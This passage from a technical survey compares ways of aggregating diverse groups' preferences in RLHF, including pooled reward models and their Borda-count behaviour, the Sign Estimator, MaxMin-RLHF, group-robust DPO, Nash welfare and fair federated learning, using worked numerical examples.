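### Pooling comparisons is different from averaging rewards

So far the server has had access to each group's reward. Standard RLHF instead pools everyone's comparisons and fits a single reward model to them. In general, this model does not learn the average of people's utilities (the value each person places on an answer).

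Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when a choice depends on something the reward model never sees, such as who is choosing. They prove that the fitted scores then rank answers by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to the other answers:

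$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}P(a\succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers, and the proof assumes unlimited data with every pair compared equally often.

Their motivating case is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning it raises average utility by 1.2 points. But 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out, so the pooled reward model scores the omission higher.

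With three or more answers, pooling may not follow the majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Average win rate against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 20% |

Answer A has the highest average utility and beats each of the others with 60% of the vote. But the pooled reward model puts B first, because B beats C unanimously. If the developer removed C from the comparisons, A would come first, so the ranking of A and B depends on which other answers the developer included.

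Pooling ranks answers by average utility under some conditions, for example when people's deviations from the average are independent across answers and follow the same distribution for each. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, since opinions differ much more about mentioning the grant than about most other advice. More data wouldn't help, because the comparisons would look exactly the same if the low-income students gained 2 points instead of 10, even though mentioning the grant would then lower average utility by 0.4. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons like these.

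They don't treat every departure from average utility as a fault. Borda count gives less weight to extreme utilities, which hurts the low-income students but also limits the influence of people with extreme views.

Their experiment shows that pooling preferences can make a reward model favor harmful answers more often. They used a public dataset in which half the comparisons were labeled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, and tested the reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for a model trained on both halves. A variant that predicts a range of scores for each answer could detect the mixture. The text explained 53% of the variation in its scores on the combined data, compared with 89% and 77% on the two halves separately.

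Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility pooling can lose in the worst case, using the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the trained policy. With a KL penalty, the ratio for RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially in $\beta$ or have no limit at all, depending on how the developer samples the comparison pairs. Here $\beta$ is the Bradley–Terry parameter for how closely choices track utility. For Nash Learning from Human Feedback, a method that looks for a policy no other policy can beat in head-to-head comparisons, the worst-case ratio is only about $\beta/2$. Ordinary data may come nowhere near these worst cases.

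This problem affects some federated designs more than others. FedBis produces one selector for everyone, so it faces much the same problem as a pooled reward model. If each group scores rollouts separately, averaging the scores gives the actual mean of the group rewards, but disagreement within a group stays hidden. If a group's scorer learned from its members' comparisons, the Borda result applies within that group.

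### The Sign Estimator

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, propose a fix for pooled data that changes only the training loss. They begin with a failure like the Pell Grant case, except that people choose with some randomness. Suppose 70% of people gain 1 point from an option and 30% lose 10. The average is −2.3, so the option is bad for the population. Under Bradley–Terry, those who gain choose it in about 73% of comparisons, and those who lose almost never do. Overall it wins 51.2% of the time, so the pooled reward model scores it as an improvement.

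The reason is how the usual loss weights people. For normally distributed data and linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues show that the fitted model is a weighted average of people's preferences, in which each person's weight is the variance of their choices. That variance is 0.25 for someone who picks an option half the time and about 0.01 for someone who picks it 99% of the time. The paper's formula implies that a very confident person's influence levels off above zero, because their weight shrinks about as fast as the strength of their preference grows, although the paper itself concludes that the most confident people are ignored in the limit.

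The Sign Estimator replaces the usual loss with one that counts only whether the reward model ranks the chosen answer first, regardless of the margin. This loss is lowest when the model ranks each pair as the majority does. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority on every pair prefers the answer with the higher average utility, so the estimator recovers the correct ranking. Because this loss gives no usable gradient, the researchers train on a smooth approximation and sharpen it over time.

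This would fix the example with answers A, B and C, where the majorities agree with average utility. It wouldn't fix the 70/30 example, where the option still wins 51.2% of comparisons and the Sign Estimator therefore makes the same mistake as ordinary RLHF. The theory excludes this kind of asymmetry, in which a small group has a lot at stake and a large group has little.

Aouad and colleagues tested the Sign Estimator on 200 simulated people. They built each one from a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini predict that person's choices on 43,834 pairs of chatbot answers. They compared each fitted reward model with the simulated population's true average. With 200,000 training examples, the angle between the fitted and true preference vectors fell from 63° under the usual loss to 41° under the Sign Estimator. The share of pairs that the fitted model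 ranked differently from the true average fell from roughly 13% to under 8%. A rival method that sorts people into two to five types also improved on ordinary RLHF when it used two types, but did less well than the Sign Estimator.

These gains came even though the simulated preferences didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption. But the simulated people disagreed only mildly, and their choice probabilities differed by an average of 10 percentage points. The experiment scored reward models against the population average and trained no policy, so it can't show which groups would have gained. Shapira and colleagues use pooled data differently, learning a set of reward functions. For any two answers, the fraction of reward functions that score the first higher should match the fraction of people who prefer it.

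### The hidden weights in pooled RLHF

Wojtowicz and colleagues describe pooled RLHF as a lottery. Under their assumptions, the trained model gives each person the same expected welfare as a model that answers each question by copying the choice of a randomly drawn labeller. They assume that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features, that the mix of questions is the same in training and in use, and that the model samples its answers with the probabilities the reward model predicts.

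In the Pell Grant case, such a model would mention the grant 20% of the time, whereas the Borda result seems to imply that it never would. The results differ in the last step, where Siththaranjan and colleagues consider a policy that always picks the highest-scoring answer, while Wojtowicz and colleagues consider one that samples. RLHF with a weak KL penalty moves towards the first policy. Under both policies, a group gains influence by supplying more labels, so the developer sets the weights by recruiting labellers, perhaps without realising it.

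Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted a separate preference model to each participant in four datasets of real choices, then estimated how much total welfare would be lost by following one participant drawn at random, with equal chances for all. Pooled RLHF comes close to this lottery when labellers choose consistently and label equally often.

| Choices | Welfare lost relative to the best possible total |
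|---|---|
| Allocating kidneys to patients | 15.7% |
| Answers from language models (2,387 people) | 26.0% |
| Distributing donated food | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% |

The losses were larger where majorities were narrower. On the language-model data, some people would also have been better off with a model that chose between answers at random. This was true under both pooled RLHF and the policy that maximised total welfare, so even a perfect estimate of average utility would not prevent it.

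### Does averaging favour the majority?

Srewa and colleagues make the common claim that simple averaging "tends to favor majority groups". In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026) set out to demonstrate this for pooled reward models. They simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The raters made 971 comparisons over 20 prompts. They fitted one reward model to all the training data and compared it with their own method, Preference-Aware RLHF (PA-RLHF), which sorts the raters into three clusters and fits a separate reward model to each.

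| Group, as named in the paper | One reward model | PA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| "Majority" | 56.2% | 63.5% |
| First "minority" | 41.2% | 68.8% |
| Second "minority" | 40.3% | 73.1% |
| All raters | 46.9% | 67.9% |

The figures are the percentages of held-out comparisons each method predicted correctly. The gap between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

The experiment doesn't support the claim about majorities, because all three groups had 20 raters by design. The single reward model was also right less than half the time, and only slightly more than half the time for its best group, so it had hardly learned anyone's preferences. The test set came from a quarter of the raters, which leaves about 80 comparisons per group and a margin of error of around 11 points on each group's accuracy. The large overall improvement is probably real, but the narrowing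 of the gap could be due to chance. The reward models were simple logistic regressions, and Gopinadh and colleagues didn't use them to train a language model. The study does show that a single reward model can fail badly when groups of equal size have incompatible preferences.

Whether averaging favours a majority depends on the weights. Pooling the data or weighting groups by data size favours whoever supplied the most comparisons. If every group has equal weight, population has no effect. The countries in Srewa and colleagues' study include India, with about 1.4 billion people, and Australia, with about 27 million. Both count once, so each Australian has roughly 50 times the influence of each Indian.

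Equal weighting favours groups that resemble other groups. Suppose the share of people answering yes to a question is 0.2 in India and 0.8 in Australia, Canada, Germany and the United States. The equal-weight average is 0.68. The four similar countries have about half a billion people between them, and weighting by population would give about 0.36. On this question, the average rule would favour a minority of the people because they make up a majority of the clients. If the rewards used plain distance, the model would settle at 0.8 and India's share would have no effect.

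This gives considerable power to whoever draws the boundaries between clients. In the running example, merging the 0.9 and 0.8 groups into a single client with a share of 0.85 lowers the best $x$ from 0.633 to 0.525, even though nobody's opinion has changed. Splitting the 0.2 group into two identical clients has the same effect.

Averaging over overlapping groups counts some people several times. The US groups that Srewa and colleagues plot are Protestants, conservatives, men, people earning over $100,000, Southerners, white people, people who didn't finish high school, and Republicans. A white, conservative, Protestant, Republican man who lives in the South and earns $120,000 belongs to at least seven of these groups, while a Black, liberal, nonreligious Democratic woman from Boston with a degree and a modest salary belongs to none. The eight groups come from a larger set of clients that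 may be better balanced, but weighting groups equally can't guarantee that each person counts equally.

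## Protecting the worst-served group

In the running example, the average rule gives the 0.2 group a reward of 0.812, while the other two groups receive more than 0.92. A developer can instead maximize the lowest reward, an aim known in social choice theory as egalitarian or max-min. The best yes-share $x$ then drops from 0.633 to 0.55, halfway between the two most distant groups. The lowest reward rises to 0.878, and the mean falls only from 0.904 to 0.898.

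The loss to the other groups can be much larger. Suppose nine groups have a yes-share of 0.9 and a tenth has 0.2. The average rule sets $x$ to 0.83, which gives the nine groups a reward of 0.995 and the tenth 0.603. Maximising the lowest reward still sets $x$ to 0.55 and gives every group 0.878. The tenth group gains 0.27, and each of the other nine loses 0.12.

### Per-item and per-group minimums

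"The lowest reward" can mean two things when a model answers many questions. The per-item minimum takes the lowest group reward for each answer and then averages over answers. The per-group minimum averages each group's rewards over all answers and then takes the lowest of those averages:

$$\text{per-item:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{q,y}\Big[\min_i r_i(q,y)\Big]\qquad\qquad \text{per-group:}\;\max_{\pi}\,\min_i\,\mathbb{E}_{q,y}\big[r_i(q,y)\big]$$

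The two can rank policies in opposite orders, for example, when policy A favours the first group on one question and the second group on the next, while policy B gives both groups the same mediocre reward every time.

| | First group, question 1 | First group, question 2 | Second group, question 1 | Second group, question 2 | Per-item minimum, averaged | Per-group minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
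| Policy A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Policy B | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The per-item minimum ranks B above A, although both groups would choose A. It rules out compromises in which each group gets its way on some questions. That makes sense if a bad answer, such as one that insults a group's religion, does harm that good answers elsewhere can't repair. For ordinary disagreements, it gives both groups less reward than they could have had.

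The per-group minimum allows the bargain but has its own flaw. A group's average can look fine even when the group is served badly on the questions that matter to it, as long as it is served well on questions it cares little about.

The per-item rule is simpler to run than the per-group rule. When groups score rollouts, the server replaces each answer's scores with the lowest one and continues with PPO. Under the per-group rule, the server has to estimate every group's average score from a batch, then steer training towards the group with the lowest average. Papers often describe both rules as "max-min", so readers may need to check whether the formula takes the minimum over each answer's scores or over the group averages.

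### MaxMin-RLHF

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known early use of the per-group minimum in RLHF. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single pooled reward model. The pooled model learns the average of the groups' choice probabilities, weighted by $\eta(u)$, the share of the feedback that comes from group $u$. The two groups from earlier preferred answer A in 80% and 10% of comparisons. If the second group supplies a tenth of the data, the pooled model predicts 73%, which is 7 points from the first group's rate and 63 from the second's.

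The theorem turns this mismatch into a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much less reward group $u$ gets from the pooled policy than from a policy trained for it alone, with the KL penalty included in both:

$$\text{Align-Gap}\;\ge\;\frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,\big(1-\eta(u)\big)}{D^2}$$

The number $\epsilon$ measures how unusual the group is. It compares the distance between group $u$ and some other group $j$ with the distance from $j$ to its next most distant group, and the theorem needs the difference to be positive. $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty, and $\lambda_\psi$, $L_\pi$ and $D$ are constants that describe the model's features and the policy. The gap grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. (The proof sketch squares the mismatch in reward parameters, which would suggest a squared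 $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ in the bound. The direction of the result is the same either way.)

"Impossibility" is a strong word for this theorem, which compares a shared policy with one made for a single group. No shared policy, including a max-min policy, can match that standard for several groups that disagree. At $x=0.55$ in the running example, the 0.9 and 0.2 groups are both 0.122 short of the perfect reward that a model of their own would earn. The theorem is a reason to keep the groups' rewards separate, but choosing the minimum rather than the average needs a separate argument, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the egalitarian principle.

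Their algorithm has two stages. The first finds the groups, since the method assumes that nobody has labelled them:

1. Start with a fixed number of reward models.
2. Assign each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most likely.
3. Retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, and repeat until the assignments settle.

In the second stage, the algorithm repeatedly computes every group's expected reward under the current policy and takes a PPO step on the reward of the lowest-scoring group alone. In the running example, training from $x=0.633$ would first lower $x$ to help the 0.2 group. Once $x$ fell below 0.55, the 0.9 group would be worst off and the next step would raise $x$ again, so training would hover around 0.55. In federated training, the clients are usually the groups, so only the second stage is needed.

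Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 with film reviews. A simulated majority, 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the remaining 20% preferred short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were too long for the minority, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy test because each group was indifferent to what the other wanted, so a short, positive review could satisfy both.

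The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating the users. When two groups were equal in size, a single reward model was correct on 67% of test comparisons for one and 70% for the other. When one group outnumbered the other by two to one, accuracy for the smaller group fell to 49%, and at ten to one it fell to 42%. The clustering stage sorted all the simulated users correctly after four iterations. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with those of the original Tulu2-7B. The table gives the win rates for three pairs of user groups. Where the groups differ in size, group B is the smaller one.

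| Users | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, even mix | One reward model, 10:1 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, group A | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| First pair, group B | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second pair, group A | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| Second pair, group B | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third pair, group A | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| Third pair, group B | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

The large differences occur with the 10:1 mix, but the even mix is the fairer comparison because Chakraborty and colleagues describe the data used to train MaxMin-RLHF's reward models as evenly split. With the even mix, MaxMin-RLHF leads in all six rows by about 3 points on average, but each win rate is based on 50 prompts and has a margin of error of about 14 points. The experiment also doesn't test averaging the same two learned reward models, which is the most important comparison for choosing an aggregation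 rule. Some or all of the gain could come from learning a separate reward model for each group, with little added by taking the minimum.

### Group Robust Preference Optimization

A few months later, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, applied the per-group minimum to DPO. (The method shares its initials, GRPO, with the unrelated and now far more common group relative policy optimization.) Each group $g$ has its own DPO loss $\mathcal{L}_g$, and the aim is to make the largest of these losses as small as possible:

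$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{g}\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi)\;=\;\min_{\pi}\,\max_{w}\,\sum_{g}w_g\,\mathcal{L}_g(\pi),\qquad w_g\ge 0,\;\;\sum_g w_g=1$$

The right-hand side is a game in which one player sets the policy to lower the weighted loss and the other sets the weights to raise it. This helps in practice because the weights can move gradually, whereas MaxMin-RLHF jumps from one group to another. At each step, the algorithm draws a comparison from some group $g$ and computes its loss $\ell$. It multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta\,\ell N/N_g)$, rescales all the weights to sum to one, and takes a gradient step on the comparison in proportion to the new weight. The factor $N/N_g$, the total number of comparisons divided by the group's own, compensates for small groups being drawn less often.

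Differences in loss accumulate in the weights. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.7 and 0.6 for 100 steps, then with $\eta=0.1$ the first group's weight ends up about 2.7 times the second's. Ramesh and colleagues prove that the error of this procedure shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ steps. The proof requires a convex loss, so it applies when only the last layer of a network is trained, but not when the whole network is.

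The method also adds the group's name or description to the prompt. The model can then answer differently for Japan and for Nigeria, so the groups no longer have to share one $x$. Ramesh and colleagues show that the worst-case and ordinary objectives then have the same ideal policy, the one that serves each group as well as possible. The weights matter only because a real model has limited data and capacity and learns some groups less well than others. The minimum in this method therefore protects groups that are hard to learn, but it doesn't settle conflicts between groups that must receive the same answer, as in the experiments of Srewa and colleagues.

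In simulations with two groups and 300 comparisons, the method reduced the worst group's error in every setting. A simpler remedy, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size, helped when the groups differed in size but had no effect when they were the same size and had different preferences.

To test on real opinions, Ramesh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They used a squared loss instead of the DPO loss, because DPO tends to push the preferred answer's probability towards certainty. Over five runs, the worst country's loss and accuracy both improved, and the gap between countries narrowed. The algorithm put extra weight on the second and fifth groups. If the numbering follows the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. Even before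 preference training, the base model was worse at telling these groups' preferred answers from their rejected ones, so the disadvantage had little to do with sample size.

In every comparison in the training data, a country's most popular option beat another option drawn at random, so an option with 51% support looked the same as one with 95%. The experiment therefore can't show whether a minimum brings a model closer to a country's actual distribution of answers. Ramesh and colleagues also report that their method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

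Both sets of experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small even for 2024 and the comparisons left out the plain average of separate group rewards. *MPO* (2025), a method for mixing models each aligned to a different preference, shows that the max-min objective generalises the weighted sum of rewards by choosing the weights that make the best achievable total as low as possible. In the running example, those weights are one half for the 0.9 group, one half for the 0.2 group and zero for the 0.8 group, and the weighted mean of the shares is 0.55. A developer who knew the right weights in advance could therefore reach the max-min policy with an ordinary weighted average.

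### Rules between the average and the minimum

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, give a family of rules with a single setting, $\alpha$, that runs from the minimum through the average to the maximum:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_N)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big)$$

At $\alpha=0$, where the formula is undefined, the rule is the plain average. The result approaches the lowest reward as $\alpha \to -\infty$ and the highest as $\alpha \to +\infty$. For negative $\alpha$, the result exceeds the lowest reward by at most $\log N/|\alpha|$, which is about 0.11 for three groups and $\alpha=-10$.

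The derivative shows how the rule treats each group. A small rise in group $i$'s reward raises the result by

$$\frac{e^{\alpha r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\alpha r_j}}$$

times as much. These fractions sum to one, so the rule acts as a weighted average that gives more weight to groups with lower rewards when $\alpha$ is negative. At the best $x$ for $\alpha=-10$ in the running example, the 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 groups have weights of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45.

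| Rule | Best yes-share $x$ | Reward from the 0.9 group | Reward from the 0.8 group | Reward from the 0.2 group | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\alpha=0$) | 0.633 | 0.929 | 0.972 | 0.812 | 0.904 |
| $\alpha=-1$ | 0.617 | 0.920 | 0.966 | 0.826 | 0.904 |
| $\alpha=-10$ | 0.567 | 0.889 | 0.946 | 0.865 | 0.900 |
| Minimum ($\alpha\to-\infty$) | 0.550 | 0.878 | 0.938 | 0.878 | 0.898 |

Setting $\alpha$ to −1 has little effect because the three rewards are close together. Doubling every reward has the same effect on the choice of $x$ as doubling $\alpha$, so a value of $\alpha$ that worked on one reward scale may not work on another.

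Park and colleagues justify the family with six axioms from social choice theory. In their usual form, these are:

- **Monotonicity:** raising a group's reward, with the rest unchanged, doesn't make the result worse.
- **Symmetry:** swapping two groups' rewards changes nothing.
- **Continuity:** small changes in the rewards cause only small changes in the result.
- **Independence of unconcerned agents:** groups that are indifferent between two answers don't affect which of the two wins.
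- **Translation independence:** adding the same constant to every group's rewards doesn't change the choice.
- **Pigou–Dalton transfer:** moving some reward from a better-off group to a worse-off one, without reversing their order, doesn't make the result worse.

The last axiom, Pigou–Dalton, holds only when $\alpha$ is zero or below, although Park and colleagues present the family for any $\alpha$. With $\alpha=-1$, for example, rewards of 1 and 0 score 0.38, while rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.5, so the equal pair ranks higher, as the axiom requires. With $\alpha=1$, the equal pair still scores 0.5, but the unequal pair scores 0.62 and ranks higher.

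The plain minimum scores two answers the same if the group with the lowest reward is indifferent between them, even if all the other groups strongly prefer one. A stricter version called leximin compares the lowest rewards first and breaks ties with the second lowest, then the third, and so on.

The rule applies to each answer separately, so as $\alpha \to -\infty$ it approaches the minimum group score on each answer. For the two policies above, A still scores higher than B at $\alpha=-10$ (0.57 against 0.55), and B overtakes it at about $\alpha=-14$. A moderate $\alpha$ can therefore protect low-scoring groups without ruling out every trade-off between groups.

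Park and colleagues, who also design a payment scheme to discourage misreporting, offer a version that pools the groups' answer shares directly. For an answer $a$ to which group $i$ gives probability $P_i(a)$, the pooled probability is proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_i P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

Under a standard model of choice and a suitable common scale for the rewards, this is equivalent to the rule for rewards. In its minimum form, the pooled share of each answer depends on the lowest support it has in any group. In the running example, that is 0.2 for yes and 0.1 for no, so the pooled yes-share is 0.2/0.3, or 0.667. This is further from the 0.2 group than the plain mean of 0.633. The formula protects against answers that some group almost never gives (here, no), so whether it helps a particular group depends on which quantity the minimum is taken over.

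### Nash welfare

A different compromise multiplies the groups' rewards instead of adding them. This is Nash welfare, which Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study alongside the average and the minimum. If $V_i(\pi)$ is group $i$'s average reward under policy $\pi$, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{N}V_i(\pi)\Big)^{1/N}$$

Nash welfare is the product of the groups' utilities, which falls to zero if any of them does, so no group can end up with nothing. A given percentage gain counts the same for every group, so an extra 0.1 counts more for a group with utility 0.2 than for one with 0.8. In the running example, Nash welfare sets $x$ to 0.615 and gives the 0.2 group a utility of 0.828, close to the result for $\alpha=-1$.

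Zhong and colleagues place all three objectives in the isoelastic family, $\big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i V_i^{\alpha}\big)^{1/\alpha}$, where $\alpha=1$ gives the average, $\alpha=0$ the Nash product and $\alpha\to-\infty$ the minimum. Park and colleagues' rule also uses $\alpha$, but on a different scale, so "$\alpha=0$" in a paper may refer to either the average or the Nash product.

Doubling one group's rewards doesn't change the Nash optimum, so a group can't gain influence by scaling up its rewards. Shifting the zero point does change the optimum. In the running example, subtracting 0.5 from every group's rewards moves the best $x$ from 0.615 to 0.599, while adding 10 instead moves it to 0.632, almost the same as under averaging. Comparison data can't determine where zero should be, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes only the differences between scores. Zhong and colleagues add a constant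 large enough to keep all rewards positive and acknowledge that a different constant could lead to a different best policy.

An example with three answers illustrates the case for going beyond pooled data. Half the population gives A, B and C rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the other half gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Pooled comparisons are even for every pair, so a pooled reward model scores all three answers equally. The average rule does too, since each answer averages 0.5. The Nash product and the minimum both choose B. This holds when the model must always give the same answer. A model that answers A half the time and C half the time also gives each half of the population 0.5 on average, so the per-group minimum rates it as highly as B, while the per-item minimum gives it zero.

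The main theorem concerns how much data a developer needs to get close to the best policy. Each of $N$ groups supplies $n$ comparisons, and each group's reward is a linear function of $d$ features that depends on only $k$ underlying dimensions, which all groups share. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy's welfare falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times

$$C^*\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\Big(k^2+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{N}+\log\frac{N}{\delta}\Big)}$$

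where $C^*$ is small if the data cover the kinds of answers the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons per group halve the bound. Extra groups also help, because they all contribute to learning the shared dimensions. The bound has the same form for the average, the Nash product and the minimum, so by this measure protecting the worst-off group needs no more data than averaging does. If some groups supply fewer comparisons than others, $n$ is the number from the smallest contributor.

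The Nash policy is also provably close to Pareto efficient, meaning no other policy could give one group much more without taking something from another. The guarantees assume linear rewards, honest feedback, known group membership and policies that always give the same answer to the same prompt. This setting is quite different from PPO on a large network.

In a simulation with 24 groups, Zhong and colleagues compared their method with pooled reward models. The pooled models stayed well short of the best Nash welfare however much data they had, even when all groups were weighted equally. The policy trained for Nash welfare also came closer to the best average and the best minimum than the pooled policy did. Keeping the groups' rewards separate seems to have mattered more than the choice of welfare function.

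There is also some evidence from people. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) used a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements intended to win the approval of a whole group. Participants wrote their opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich, and rated the model's candidate statements. The method used welfare functions from the isoelastic family. People preferred its statements to those of an ordinary prompted model more than 70% of the time, and it also outperformed a fine-tuned version without the final ranking step.

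The result most relevant to aggregation is that members were more likely to dissent when the researchers silently left their opinions out of the group's statement, which shows that individual opinions did shape it. Zhong and colleagues regard the study's findings as consistent with their own, in which training for one welfare function also brought gains on the others. Consensus statements are a favourable case, though, because a writer can look for wording that everyone accepts, whereas a survey question forces a choice between fixed options.

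### Counterparts in general federated learning

Federated learning researchers faced the same choice before RLHF became common, with prediction losses in place of rewards. *FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) traces this work to two methods from 2019. One of them, agnostic federated learning, trains for the worst mixture of the clients' data, which amounts to minimising the largest client loss. It adjusts the mixture's weights during training according to those losses. MaxMin-RLHF and Group Robust Preference Optimization follow the same principle.

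The other method, q-FFL (q-fair federated learning), is the softer option. It raises each client's loss $F_i$ to a power before adding the losses up:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p_i}{q+1}\,F_i(\theta)^{\,q+1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the client's ordinary weight. With $q=0$ this is the usual weighted average, and a larger $q$ puts more emphasis on clients with high losses. If the loss in the running example is $(x-p)^2$ and the groups have equal weights, $q=1$ gives $x=0.567$, the same value as the log-mean-exp rule with $\alpha=-10$.

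FedPCD leaves the average objective alone and corrects individual updates instead. The server computes the FedAvg update and checks whether it also makes progress for each client. Let $\tilde g_0$ be the direction of the FedAvg update and $\tilde g_i$ the direction of client $i$'s own update, all scaled to length one. The server solves

$$\min_{d}\;\tfrac12\|d-\tilde g_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde g_i\cdot d\ge\tau\;\text{ for every client } i$$

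and then rescales $d$ to the length of the original update. If FedAvg's direction already satisfies every constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the server makes the smallest correction that does.

Suppose the average update points along $(1,0)$ and one client's along $(-0.6,0.8)$. Following the average would make that client worse off. With $\tau=0.1$, the corrected direction is $(0.58,0.56)$, which still points mostly along the average but also gives the client a little progress.

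Clients that don't take part in a round would normally get no protection, so the server keeps each client's latest update for a set number of rounds. If 10% of 30 clients take part in each round and the server keeps updates from the ten previous rounds, the constraints cover about 21 clients on average instead of three. The stored updates become less accurate as the model changes.

Irshaid and colleagues tested FedPCD on three datasets at three levels of difference between clients and two participation rates. It had the highest overall accuracy in all 18 configurations and the best accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients in nearly all of them. It also reached FedAvg's final accuracy in 10% to 44% of the rounds FedAvg needed. These are general federated learning benchmarks, where clients with different data can often share a model that predicts well for all of them because each example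 has a right answer. Preferences may be harder. In the running example, when $x$ is between 0.2 and 0.9, moving it either way hurts at least one group, so no direction satisfies every constraint. A large network has far more possible directions, but the constraints still can't resolve a real conflict over the same answer.

FedPCD also gives every client the same guarantee of progress, $\tau$, whether its reward is high or low, whereas a minimum protects the level a group has reached. The server needs to see each client's update, so the method doesn't work with secure aggregation in its usual form.

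### One noisy group can steer the model

Critics can fairly say that a minimum discards most of the information, because it uses only the lowest score. In the running example, the 0.8 group's share could be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9 without changing the max-min answer. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective "might be overly conservative" and could lower average performance.

Prediction errors make this worse. If the 0.2 group's predictor wrongly puts its share at 0.1, the average rule's answer moves by 0.033 and the minimum rule's by 0.05. With ten groups, the average would move by only 0.01, but the minimum rule's answer would still move by 0.05 if the group with the wrong prediction was at one end of the range. A softer rule doesn't necessarily help. In the three-group case, the same error moves the answer by 0.041 with $\alpha=-1$ and by 0.052 with $\alpha=-10$, because the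 group's apparent disadvantage also increases its weight.

Random noise causes a separate problem for the per-item minimum. Suppose ten groups all truly rate an answer at 0.8, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten scores will be about 0.65 on average. The server then trains largely on whichever group's predictor happened to score too low, and groups with less data, whose predictors tend to be noisier, will supply the lowest score more often than they should.

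The per-group minimum handles this kind of noise well. Averaging over 1,000 answers shrinks each group's error to about 0.003, and the lowest of the ten averages is about 0.795. But averaging doesn't remove a systematic error. If the 0.2 group's scorer never returns more than 0.7, even for a perfect match, the group will look badly served whatever the value of $x$, and the best $x$ drops from 0.55 to 0.336.

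One remedy is to measure each group's shortfall from the best reward it could get, much as the alignment gap does, and minimise the largest shortfall. In this example, that restores $x=0.55$. This method requires an estimate of each group's best possible reward, which is easy to get when the reward is a distance with a known maximum but takes much more computation when it requires training a separate policy for every group.

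Ramesh and colleagues suggest mixing the worst-case and average objectives, with a parameter to set the balance, but leave the choice of its value to future work. Zhong and colleagues deal with uncertainty by scoring each policy under the least favourable rewards that still fit the data. This stops the model from relying on optimistic guesses, but it also makes a group with sparse data look worse off than it may be. If the rule then maximises the lowest group score, that group gains influence because less is known about it, and can even have the most say over the model. A developer might accept this to protect people whom the data cover poorly.

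## Weighting groups by how well they have been served

An adaptive rule doesn't require knowing the right weights in advance. The server keeps a running record of each group's rewards and gives more weight to the groups whose rewards have been lowest. The main example is APPA (Adaptive Preference Pluralistic Alignment), which Srewa and colleagues introduced in April 2026 after trying an earlier version in their 2025 comparison of aggregation rules.

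### One round of APPA

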